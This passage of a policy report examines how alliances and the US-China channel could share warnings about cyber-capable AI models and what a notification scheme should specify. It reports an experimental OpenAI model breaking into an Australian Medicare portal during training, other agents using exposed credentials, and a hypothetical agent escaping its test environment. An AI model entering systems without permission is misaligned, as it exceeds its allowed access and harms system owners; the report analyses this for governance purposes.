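The most practical part of the communiqué concerns tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imaginary crisis. The ministers compared lessons from exercises that their countries had held separately. A joint exercise would cost little. In one scenario, the NSA could learn on a Monday that a model due for release on Friday can break into well-defended networks. The players would have to get the developer's consent and clearance to share the result, then warn power companies without revealing a secret. They might find that they can't do all this before the release.

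These ministers mainly run police forces, borders and domestic security, so they don't control all the intelligence channels. But the head of the Department of Homeland Security usually represents the United States, and that department is one of the three that built the voluntary testing scheme. The group therefore has fairly close links to the people a notification scheme would need.

### The agreement between Britain and Australia

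Britain and Australia, acting on their own rather than through the Five Eyes, made the clearest promise to share information about AI capabilities when they signed a memorandum of understanding between their AI institutes. They aim to share "information and expertise on emerging AI capabilities and risks" and good practice in testing, and they plan joint research, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

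The overview, dated 25 May, sets no deadline for telling the other side about a dangerous result. Australia was still setting up its institute, so at first most of the information would probably come from London. AISI may also need developers' consent before sharing its findings.

Even so, the two institutes could run a useful trial. They could agree on a form for test results, fill it in for a model that is already public, and see whether staff in Canberra and London draw the same conclusion from it. If that worked, they could ask one developer to let AISI send the completed form to Canberra before the developer's next release.

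### What a Five Eyes pilot could do

The Five Eyes are the group best equipped to share secret notices before a model is released. When the NSA decides that a model qualifies as a covered frontier model, it could tell its four counterparts the model's name, expected release date and a short assessment of what it can do. The developer could consent when it submits the model for testing, so that nobody has to ask during an emergency. The executive order doesn't forbid this arrangement.

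The signals agencies could then pass an unclassified version to the people who protect networks. In Britain this would be easy, because the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. But if the centre told thousands of hospitals to prepare for a particular unreleased model, the news would leak within hours. It could instead tell them to install certain updates by a set date.

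Intelligence agencies aren't ideal managers for a notification scheme, since they may want to use a powerful model before others can defend against it. A dispute unrelated to AI could also interrupt notices between Five Eyes members. In the 1980s the United States cut back the intelligence it gave New Zealand because New Zealand refused visits by ships that might carry nuclear weapons.

### The G7

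The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings. The G7 has no permanent secretariat, so its work is organised by the country that holds the presidency, which changes every year. France holds it in 2026 and the United States takes over in 2027.

The G7's digital ministers made commitments on AI safety in Paris on 29 May, according to the UK government's *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026). They met again online on 20 October. Jiji Press reports that they discussed how to share information and ensure rapid reporting when advanced AI is involved in a cyberattack. They also agreed to "consider" common methods for assessing AI risks.

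The first topic covers incidents, so a report would come after an attack had started. The second could help earlier. For example, if Japan and France tested models with the same token limits and tools, a warning from one would be more useful to the other. But agreeing to consider a common method does not commit anyone to using it, and the AI institutes have already done much of the technical work.

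The G7's main advantage is that it includes both the United States and the EU. Most of the leading developers outside China are American, while the EU has binding rules on reporting serious AI incidents. The G7 would be a natural place to negotiate the confidentiality arrangement that the Commission needs before it can share developers' reports with foreign regulators. Its discussions about "trusted partners" at Evian in June dealt with access to models rather than notification.

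The G7 also has some working channels. In 1997 its members, then meeting with Russia as the G8, set up a network of police contacts available around the clock to help preserve electronic evidence, which has since expanded to many other countries. The G7 finance ministries and central banks have a Cyber Expert Group, co-led by the US Treasury and the Bank of England, which has rehearsed a response to a large cyberattack on the financial system. Trump's executive order also puts the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws.

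A pilot could build on that financial group. When an attack seriously disrupts a bank or payment system, the country's finance ministry would send the other members a short form within a day. The ministry would say on the form whether the attacker used an AI model, and could answer "unknown". Victims often can't tell, so if governments had to establish that AI was involved before reporting, they would send few reports and send them late.

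The American presidency could limit what the G7 sets up. The United States planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, so it probably wouldn't want one in the G7 either. A scheme that uses the existing financial group would be easier to defend because it needs no new institution.

### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. By June 2026 it included 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Critics say it is non-binding and unfocused, and leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico.

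On 15 November ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow a week later, according to A News, which cites the Financial Times.

The signatories promise to protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure", which includes ports, energy supplies and communications networks. "Sensitive technologies" covers software and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and whose theft or misuse could threaten national security. The weights of a cyber-capable model could reasonably fit this definition, though the declaration doesn't mention them. The full text, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), has no provision for telling other members what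 a new model can do.

It does promise working groups. The US State Department proposed five, including one on "SI security and resilience". A notification pilot could start there, with stolen models as the obvious subject. If thieves copy a model's weights, they can remove its safeguards and run it wherever they have enough chips, and the developer can't cut them off. The victim's government could warn the other members as soon as it confirmed the theft, without revealing any test results.

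This would fill a gap, because the Californian and EU rules on stolen weights require developers to file reports but don't require governments to warn each other. Some Pax Silica members, including the United Arab Emirates, are also building large data centres for American AI companies, so they may themselves have to guard weights one day.

Trust would be a problem for more detailed warnings. Several signatories have advanced spying services but no common arrangement for protecting secrets. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, linked the United Arab Emirates to an attempt to put spyware on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a human-rights activist. A government might be willing to tell the Emirates that someone had stolen a model, but not how the thieves got in.

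### The four groups compared

| Group | Members | Channels and staff | Closest step to notification in 2026 | Possible pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quad | Australia, India, Japan, United States | Foreign ministries; no permanent staff | Closer cybersecurity cooperation, without details | Unclassified notices when a model is released |
| Five Eyes | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | Classified networks and staff posted in partner agencies | Ministers discuss which models need more scrutiny | Secret notices before release |
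| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States; the EU takes part | Police contacts on call; a cyber group for finance officials | Ministers discuss rapid reporting of AI-related attacks | Reports of serious attacks on banks |
| San Francisco Declaration (Pax Silica) | Ten signatories, including India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States | Working groups planned | Promise to protect sensitive technology | Warnings about stolen model weights |

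The United States is the only country in all four groups, and its companies make most of the relevant models. If the US government kept a test result to itself, the other members of each group would have little to share.

### The states that would hear nothing

The four groups contain 15 countries between them, counting only the ten signatories as members of Pax Silica. None of the 15 is in Africa or Latin America. If the European Commission passed every warning to all 27 EU members, the total would rise to 39. The UN has 193 members, so more than 150 would still have no right to a warning.

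Leaving these countries out can also harm the countries that get warnings. Criminals often break into poorly protected computers in one country and use them to attack another. A Brazilian internet provider that installs a patch in time therefore also protects targets in Canada that criminals could have attacked through its customers' computers.

China objects to such groups for political reasons. After the San Francisco signing, its foreign ministry said it opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an exclusive small circle. China has an interest in weakening a coalition that excludes it, but a government in Ghana or Peru could make the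 same complaint without that motive.

A small group can still be the right place to start, because it can agree faster and a secret is less likely to leak from five governments than from 193. It can also bring in others later. In 2023 the British and American cyber agencies led the writing of guidelines for building AI systems securely, and agencies from 18 countries endorsed them, including Chile and Nigeria. But those guidelines were public, and states will be much more cautious about admitting newcomers to a scheme that shares confidential information about unreleased models.

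The objection is strongest when a group keeps a warning to itself after the need for secrecy has passed. Members could avoid this by agreeing in advance to publish a short version of the warning on the day a model is released. Network operators everywhere would then know to update their software sooner, even if only a few governments had seen the full test results.

### Chatham House's case for middle powers

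Chatham House wants countries without leading AI developers to coordinate with each other. These "middle powers" include wealthy states such as Britain, France and Japan. In its view, the alternative is to align with the United States or China in return for access to models.

The Chatham House paper accepts that aligning with the United States or China has some merit, because the next big advance will probably come from one of them. A country might offer data, energy or favourable treatment to an American or Chinese company in return for access, but this doesn't guarantee it the best models during a crisis. The US directive, issued nine days after the paper was published, was strong evidence for this argument. Britain's request for an exemption failed, even though Britain was about as closely aligned with the United States as any country could be.

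Middle powers would coordinate in three ways. They would first strengthen the existing network of AI institutes so that it could share threat information and support teams that respond to attacks across borders. They would also set up groups with companies to exchange warnings, as the cybersecurity industry already does. Finally, they would prepare diplomatic backchannels for a crisis, perhaps in Switzerland, Singapore or Britain.

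In April Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would work on AI security with France, Germany, Canada and other middle powers, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Many countries had shown an interest in learning from AISI after it tested Mythos Preview. Kendall added that this cooperation should not be seen as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States.

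That relationship limits what Britain can offer its partners. It can't pass on American secrets without permission, and it will be reluctant to annoy a government whose companies supply the models. Chatham House thinks that middle powers have some influence over those companies, which want customers to trust them and have their own interest in preventing widespread disruption. This may help in negotiations with Anthropic or OpenAI, but it would not have helped much on 12 June, when the US government made the decision and Anthropic had to obey.

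Middle powers could do more with information they control themselves. They can test open-weight models and publish the results without asking a developer or the United States. They can also tell each other about attacks on their own networks. France, for example, could warn Kenya about an attack on a French hospital using a contact in the UN's cyber directory. Neither activity would give them early notice of a secret American model. For that, they would still need an arrangement with the United States or the developers.

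The proposed backchannels could help if talks between the United States and China stall, but both sides would need to trust the hosts. Two of the three proposed hosts, Britain and Singapore, have since signed the San Francisco Declaration, which China regards as part of an effort to exclude it. Switzerland has not signed, so it may now be the easiest host for China to accept.

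## Could a scheme include China and the rest of the G20?

China is the main source of advanced AI models outside the United States, but it is not a member of the Quad, the Five Eyes, the G7 or Pax Silica. It is in the G20, along with Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. In September 2026, it also agreed with the United States to set up a direct line for AI incidents.

### How the G20 works

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Members take turns holding the presidency for about a year. The presiding country chooses the topics, chairs the meetings and drafts the texts, which the leaders' personal representatives, called sherpas, then negotiate. Members decide by consensus, and their agreements aren't legally binding.

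The G20's priorities can change quickly from one presidency to the next. When the United States took over the presidency in December 2025, it announced three themes: less regulation, affordable and secure energy, and new technology, according to Martí Noticias' *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*. Britain, which holds the presidency next, reportedly wants an AI safety pact.

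The G20 is a poor channel for secret warnings because it has no office with a duty officer and a secure line. A member that wanted to warn the others about a dangerous model could send the warning to the presidency, which the United States holds this year and the United Kingdom will hold next. But each handover would bring new staff, new computers and different secrecy laws. If every member had a right to the warnings, Russian and Chinese officials would get them at the same time as everyone else.

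The G20 has no secretariat, so it has sometimes given work to an existing organisation. After two sharp rises in food prices, its agriculture ministers created the Agricultural Market Information System in 2011. The main grain-trading countries, including China, use it to share figures on harvests and stocks, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in Rome hosts its staff.

For cyberattacks, the nearest equivalent is the Financial Stability Board. It reports to the G20 and has a secretariat in Basel, and its members include Chinese, Russian and South African authorities. Stan reports that around the start of September its chair told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. In 2025 the board published a common format that banks can use to report cyber incidents and other breakdowns. Regulators could add a question about whether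 an AI model was involved. But the format covers only finance, and banks use it to report to the authorities, not to warn other governments.

### The dispute over South Africa

The G20 has recently treated agreement among the members present as consensus. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and envoys drafted the declaration without US input, according to Dawn's *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input*. Argentina didn't support the text but let the others go ahead, as Dawn's *South Africa terms G20 summit ‘win for multilateralism’* (2025) reports.

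The United States then excluded South Africa from every G20 meeting during its own presidency. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the South African government of obstructing negotiations and disclosing confidential information, among other things. Russia's sherpa, Denis Agafonov, called the exclusion "absolutely unlawful" and said no country could make such a decision alone, according to *G20 Could Become Platform for Discussing AI Regulation*, by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

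A warning system couldn't work if the host could drop a member for a year. That member would lose its warnings and have less reason to send any, even though hospitals in Johannesburg run much of the same software as hospitals in Miami. Rubio's accusation, fair or not, is also a bad sign for a confidential scheme, because governments that don't trust each other with negotiating papers are unlikely to share reports on unreleased models.

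### What ministers agreed at Chapel Hill

G20 technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. Beforehand, a White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Canada signalled it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety, according to Stan.

The meeting produced a consensus statement. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "we had all 20 countries agree", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The G20 has 21 members, including the European Union and the African Union. Fingerlakes1.com's *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026) lists China and Russia as participants, but not South Africa. The ministers call themselves those "who assembled in Chapel Hill", so they don't claim to speak for the whole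 group.

The G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement asks each member to write its own rules for new technology and to "preserve national sovereignty", though members can still take part in international talks. It doesn't commit members to report AI incidents to each other or to test models together. It neither creates a new body nor rules one out, so the United States got the emphasis it wanted without an explicit ban.

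The ministers went further on supply chains. They want to share non-sensitive data on global production capacity voluntarily, so that governments can spot disruptions in real time. The United States, China and Russia can therefore accept the idea of rapid warnings, at least for supply disruptions. On AI models, the ministers encourage members to "advance measurement science" and to cooperate more in using the technology. This is a very modest start, though better measurement could eventually make it easier for one country to interpret another's test results.

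The ministers also adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under these principles, governments should apply the rules they already have for each sector and write new ones only where existing law can't deal with a new problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the example of delivery drones, which aviation rules weren't designed for. A government that wanted a notification scheme could make a similar argument, since no existing agreement requires states to warn each other about a cyber-capable model. It could also cite the principles' support for "voluntary international cooperation".

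### The draft for Miami

G20 leaders are due to meet near Miami on 14–15 December. In early November a Russian deputy foreign minister, Alexander Pankin, said the draft declaration focused on economic problems and that parts of it needed a lot of work, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *МИД РФ сообщил о начале работы над декларацией саммита G20 в Майами*. By 4 December the text was at an advanced stage, but members still disagreed about trade, a Russian ambassador said in Vesti's *Посол Бердыев заявил о разногласиях по итоговой декларации саммита G20*.

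The trade dispute is serious. Oskolkova (2026) reports in *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20* that the United States wants to revise world trade rules in a way that would legitimise its tariffs, and that other members object. Negotiators planned a last round of talks for 11–12 December. Neither Oskolkova nor Pankin mentions AI, but both accounts are Russian and concentrate on the economy, so the draft may still contain a paragraph on AI.

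The leaders may also fail to agree on any text. When G20 foreign ministers met in Atlanta in October, the United States issued a chair's statement, which the host writes alone and which doesn't commit the other members, according to *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, an article produced by The Rio Times' automated system.

Agafonov thinks the G20 would probably be a suitable place to discuss an AI agreement because it brings together different points of view. Russia has an interest in a forum that can't easily exclude it, but he has a point about discussion. For example, G20 members could agree on what counts as a serious AI incident without revealing secrets.

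### The US-China channel

The idea of a hotline for AI incidents predates Mythos Preview. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed one shortly after American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments then held no official AI dialogue for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

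Mythos Preview gave the United States and China a reason to resume talks. In early May, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cited security concerns about the model when they called for new talks. Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to a government dialogue, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed to reporters (South China Morning Post, 2026).

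On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's state news agency said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American proposal left out chip export controls. That was probably wise, because a dispute over chips could have blocked everything else.

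Six days later, the two governments announced they would set up the channel and speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry called it a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House described it in similar terms.

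By mid-November the channel still wasn't working. VOA reported that people briefed on the preparations had told Reuters the two sides mostly relied on direct contact between senior officials. Direct contact may be enough for planning a summit, but it's risky in an emergency, such as an AI agent moving through a power company's network overnight.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese readout, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The White House had not yet published its own when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together.

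The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" without giving details. In a television interview, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he described the agreement more narrowly, as covering any "major military operation". The difference matters for cyberattacks because an AI agent that breaks into a port's computers to prepare for a future attack is arguably carrying out a military decision, but few governments would call the break-in a major operation.

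In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. By Bessent's account, the Shenzhen agreement covers much more, but the Chinese wording that CNA quotes doesn't mention the military.

Less news came out about testing, although Bessent had expected the two sides to exchange methods. A Reuters report on his interview after the summit, published by AsiaOne, covers his comments on military decisions, chips and trade, but none on testing or the incident channel.

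### What counts as an incident?

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to establish a way of defining urgent safety concerns, but they later announced the channel without publishing a definition. The Straits Times reported that Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash.

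Bessent gave a partial answer on 10 November, when he said either government would be able to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

This works well for some accidents. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Bessent's description would suggest that the United States should make the call.

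The notification Bessent described works less well for open-weight models. Suppose a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 and uses it to attack a hospital in California. The developer can't see what the criminal is doing, and the Chinese government may never hear about the attack. American officials would know first, and they would probably want to ask China for help, but a request for help is different from a notification.

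Outside experts have suggested lists of AI incidents. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* gives three examples: an autonomous system that malfunctions, the theft of a leading model's weights by a non-state group, and a compromised AI system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, suggests a longer list that includes autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards, and deception that gets past safety measures. It proposes allowing about 72 hours to report them.

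Both lists have problems if the aim is to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. An AI agent that gets into the control system of a Chinese power grid and then does nothing has caused no harm, so it might not meet the GCSP article's definition of a harmful cyberattack. Chinese officials would still be alarmed and might have to decide within hours how to respond, so a call after three days would be too late. A model that deceives its testers in a California laboratory is worth studying, but Chinese officials would not mistake it for an attack.

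### Who answers?

Neither the US nor China has publicly said who would staff the channel or what the recipient should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes. Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated it, but they mainly deal with the economy. A useful call would need someone who could find the affected machines and someone else with the authority to tell the armed forces that no attack was under way.

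The United States and China already have a hotline between their capitals and another between their defence ministries. Logogram argues that a dedicated AI channel would improve on these in speed, expertise, agreed procedures and resilience. A general who answers the defence line, for example, may not understand what an AI agent is doing on a US server.

Chinese officials may find it hard to work out which Americans to approach. Bessent has publicly complained about delays at Lutnick's Commerce Department in restricting exports of certain Nvidia chips. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that China could see the internal fight and that Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to". She also thought talks on AI safety had become less likely since the scandal over Nvidia chips that smugglers allegedly diverted to China.

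Americans have had the opposite problem of knowing whom to call but getting no answer. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed to a hotline for problems with cybercrime investigations, but the dialogue it belonged to lapsed after 2017. A new hotline could easily go unanswered or lapse too.

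Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. They argue that such talks survive when officials meet regularly and keep to a narrow subject, and when both countries gain something. The sea talks are a mixed precedent because China cancelled them in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. Regular meetings would still let officials from each country get to know each other, which would help if a crisis came while the talks were running.

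### The case for including China

American officials can already ask American companies about their models, but they know much less about unreleased Chinese models. They would therefore learn more from a reliable warning from the Chinese government than from another notice from the British government. If a scheme were limited to the United States and its allies, its members would learn about new Chinese open-weight models at the same time as everyone else.

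The danger of mistaking an accident for an attack is also greatest between rivals, and warnings between allies do not reduce that danger. If an American AI agent broke into an Australian power grid, few people in Canberra would suspect the United States of starting a war. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

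People from both China and the United States have made the broader case for working together. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, writes in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that intense competition makes diplomacy essential. Sullivan had worked to keep the United States ahead in AI, so he is unlikely to be overlooking the rivalry.

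A scheme that included China would still not cover the whole risk. Criminals using downloaded models would not report to anyone, and China could choose not to report a model it wanted for its own spies. Other countries can also cover some of the risk without China's help, as Britain and the United States did when they tested Kimi K3 without needing a notice from Beijing.

### The case against telling a rival

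The objection to including China is that its officials would treat American notices as intelligence. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that US and Chinese goals for the world order are fundamentally at odds. If so, Chinese spies would learn which company to steal from when the US warned that a new model could break into well-defended networks. They could also use a report of an attack on a water utility to find weaknesses in other utilities.

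Microsoft's experience shows that this worry is realistic. The company gives selected security firms early details of flaws in its software so that they can protect their customers. In July 2025 hackers, including groups that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state, broke into organisations through flaws in its SharePoint program. Microsoft investigated whether details of the flaws had leaked from its early-warning programme, which had Chinese members, but has not publicly shown that they had. The next month, it stopped giving sample exploit code to firms in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. These firms would instead get a general written description when the patch came out.

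Chinese officials have their own reasons to hold back. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators predicted tighter controls on China and said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race. Bessent has since called for the United States to keep its lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. A Chinese official might reasonably fear that an honest report about such a model would be used to argue for more sanctions.

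Distrust has also ruined earlier talks. An American diplomat writes in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into exchanges of grievances or collapsed over unrelated issues.

These are strong objections to sharing test results and software flaws, but much weaker ones to a call about an accident, because the other government may already have noticed the intruder.

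### What a rival can safely be told

Suppose an AI agent from an American company escapes its test environment and enters a Chinese telephone network. The US government could tell China that an American AI agent is in the network, that no government agency sent it, and that the company will shut it down by two o'clock. It could also share the addresses of the servers the agent is using. Chinese engineers could then block traffic from those servers and check that it stopped on time.

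The United States would reveal very little. It would admit that a company had lost control of its software, which is embarrassing, but it wouldn't have to explain how the agent got in or how well the model performed in tests.

China could not be sure that the message was true, because a government caught spying might call the operation an accident. But the government would have to end the operation to make that story believable, and the excuse would become less convincing if the supposed accidents kept happening at naval bases. A false message would also make the other side less likely to believe a true one later, when the sender might badly need to be believed.

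| Information | Tell a rival? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent is in the rival's network and the government didn't send it | Yes | It could prevent a mistaken response |
| The agent's server addresses and shutdown time | Yes | The recipient can block the traffic and check the claim |
| Someone has stolen a model's weights | Sometimes | Defenders could prepare, but spies could look for a copy |
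| General testing methods | Usually | They can improve tests without revealing a particular result |
| Scores for an unreleased model | No | They show the size of the lead and what is worth stealing |
| Attack logs, private test questions and exploits | No | Attackers or developers could use them directly |
| A flaw with no patch | No | The software's maker needs the report, and a rival could exploit it |

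A stolen model is the hardest case. If a criminal group stole Mythos 5, Chinese banks would be in danger as well as American ones. But if Washington warned China, Chinese intelligence would learn that a copy was in circulation and might be for sale. American officials might wait until the thieves had used the model or put it online, since by then a warning would help Chinese defenders more than Chinese spies. But waiting could give the thieves several weeks to attack banks that didn't know about the theft.

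Testing methods are easier to share. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* says the United States and China don't need to exchange model weights, source code, classified data or sensitive military procedures. They could start by promising to test any AI system that supports nuclear, military or crisis decisions before using it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggests limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. For cyber tests, American and Chinese institutes could compare how they choose token limits or count successful attempts, while keeping the exercises private.

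## What would a workable notification scheme have to specify?

An agreement to share warnings about cyber-capable models must specify what triggers a notice, what it contains, when it is due, who sends it and who receives it. It must also specify how long the notice stays secret, what the recipient may do with it, and the consequences of failing to send one. The OpenAI model that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 is a good test case for these choices because the break-in did little harm, but the warning took almost three months to arrive.

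### The Medicare breach

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it didn't plan to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. It gave the model research questions to answer from published statistics. One was about government spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website about Australia's public health insurance, and found a way to make the server run its commands without a password.

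This happened at about 4–5 am on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released to parliament, to reconstruct most of what followed. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian summary of Guardian Australia's reporting, is the source for the meeting on 1 September.

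| Australian date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the break-in | 54 |
| 1 September | Sam Altman meets Australia's deputy prime minister and doesn't mention it | 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs the portal, keeps for security tips from the public | 83 |
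| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw, tells the national signals agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives a figure one day higher because it is based on the date of the break-in in California and the date of the email in Australia.

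OpenAI knew by 12 August, so it waited at least 29 days. Any of the usual reporting deadlines would have shortened the wait.

| Deadline, counted from 12 August | Notice due | How late the email was |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 13 August | 28 days |
| 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days |
| 15 days | 27 August | 14 days |

Even under the 15-day deadline, the government would have received a warning before Altman's meeting. With a 72-hour deadline and the same slow handling in Australia, the portal would have gone offline around 20 August instead of 15 September.

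None of these deadlines would have affected the first 54 days, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the break-in. It found out only when it went back through billions of old runs after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A notification scheme therefore also needs to require a search of the logs of any agent with internet access within a set time. Searching so many runs would be expensive, but in this case it could have saved more time than any reporting deadline.

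### What should trigger a notice?

Governments could ask for a notice when a model's training compute passes a set threshold, when the model reaches a certain test score, when its developer judges it dangerous, or after an incident.

Notification could be triggered by the amount of computing used to train a model, which a developer knows roughly before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) favours this trigger because people often learn what a model can do only after training or even release. It would also affect just a few companies, once or twice a year each. But supporters disagree about where to set the threshold. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and one paper they cite would revise the figure as often as every couple of months.

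A test score says much more about hacking ability. However, it comes later, and it depends on token limits, tools and luck.

A developer can judge a model dangerous before anyone outside the company tests it. Anthropic had already decided to hold back Mythos Preview when it announced the model. But if a company has to report every model it finds dangerous, it has a reason not to look very hard. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) address the same weakness in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*. They want governments to notify a parliamentary committee when they authorise an autonomous cyber weapon, and they worry that officials could avoid the duty by never making the internal finding that triggers it. They therefore tie the duty to the authorisation itself, which officials can't skip if they want to use the weapon.

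For AI models, the equivalent could be when a developer first gives an outside customer or partner access, which it must do to sell the model. Withholding a model from the public because of its hacking skill could also trigger a notice, since a company that does so has clearly judged the model to be dangerous.

A workable scheme has to define "incident" in terms that tired people can apply quickly. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions bury serious reports among trivial ones, and would keep the sharing of near misses voluntary. The worry is reasonable, but a definition based on harm would have excluded the Medicare breach. Services Australia rated its impact as low, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. A better test is whether an AI agent got into someone else's computer, or ran commands on it, without permission.

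OpenAI's models interacted with four Australian systems that summer, and the test works fairly well on them. The Medicare portal clearly qualifies. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare doesn't, because the models failed to get past its controls and the material they downloaded appears to have been public. The other two cases are arguable. In New South Wales, a public crime-mapping tool supplied the credentials the model used for its requests, and in Victoria the agents found an exposed access key. Developers should report doubtful cases like these too, because only the owner of a system knows what it meant to leave open.

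These triggers can be combined. The one based on computing power would give governments an early alert with little detail, first outside access would require a fuller notice, and a break-in would require a report regardless of the model's size.

### What should the notice contain?

In the least revealing notice, a government confirms only that a review took place. Under Malik and colleagues' scheme, the government would confirm that it had established who was responsible for the weapon and weighed the likely damage against the purpose. It would describe the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects but withhold the classified evidence. In an AI version, the US government might tell Britain that the NSA had finished testing a model by an agreed method, and that the developer had reported the flaws it found to the software makers.

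A government could send this sentence about its most secret model, but an official could write the same sentence if nobody had done the work. Malik and colleagues would let the committee question the reviewers in private, because a false story is harder to keep up under questioning than on paper. They say they know of no direct test of this idea. An AI institute could let a visiting specialist from an allied country do something similar, but it's hard to imagine Chinese officials questioning the NSA's testers.

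Network operators also can't do much if they know only that a review happened. A one-page form with the release date and main test result would help them more, but rivals would learn more from it too.

The first message after a break-in should answer the victim's immediate questions: which system was breached, when, from which addresses, whether the agent is still active, and whom to call. OpenAI's email did some of this. It explained roughly how the model had got in and offered a briefing.

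### How quickly should it arrive?

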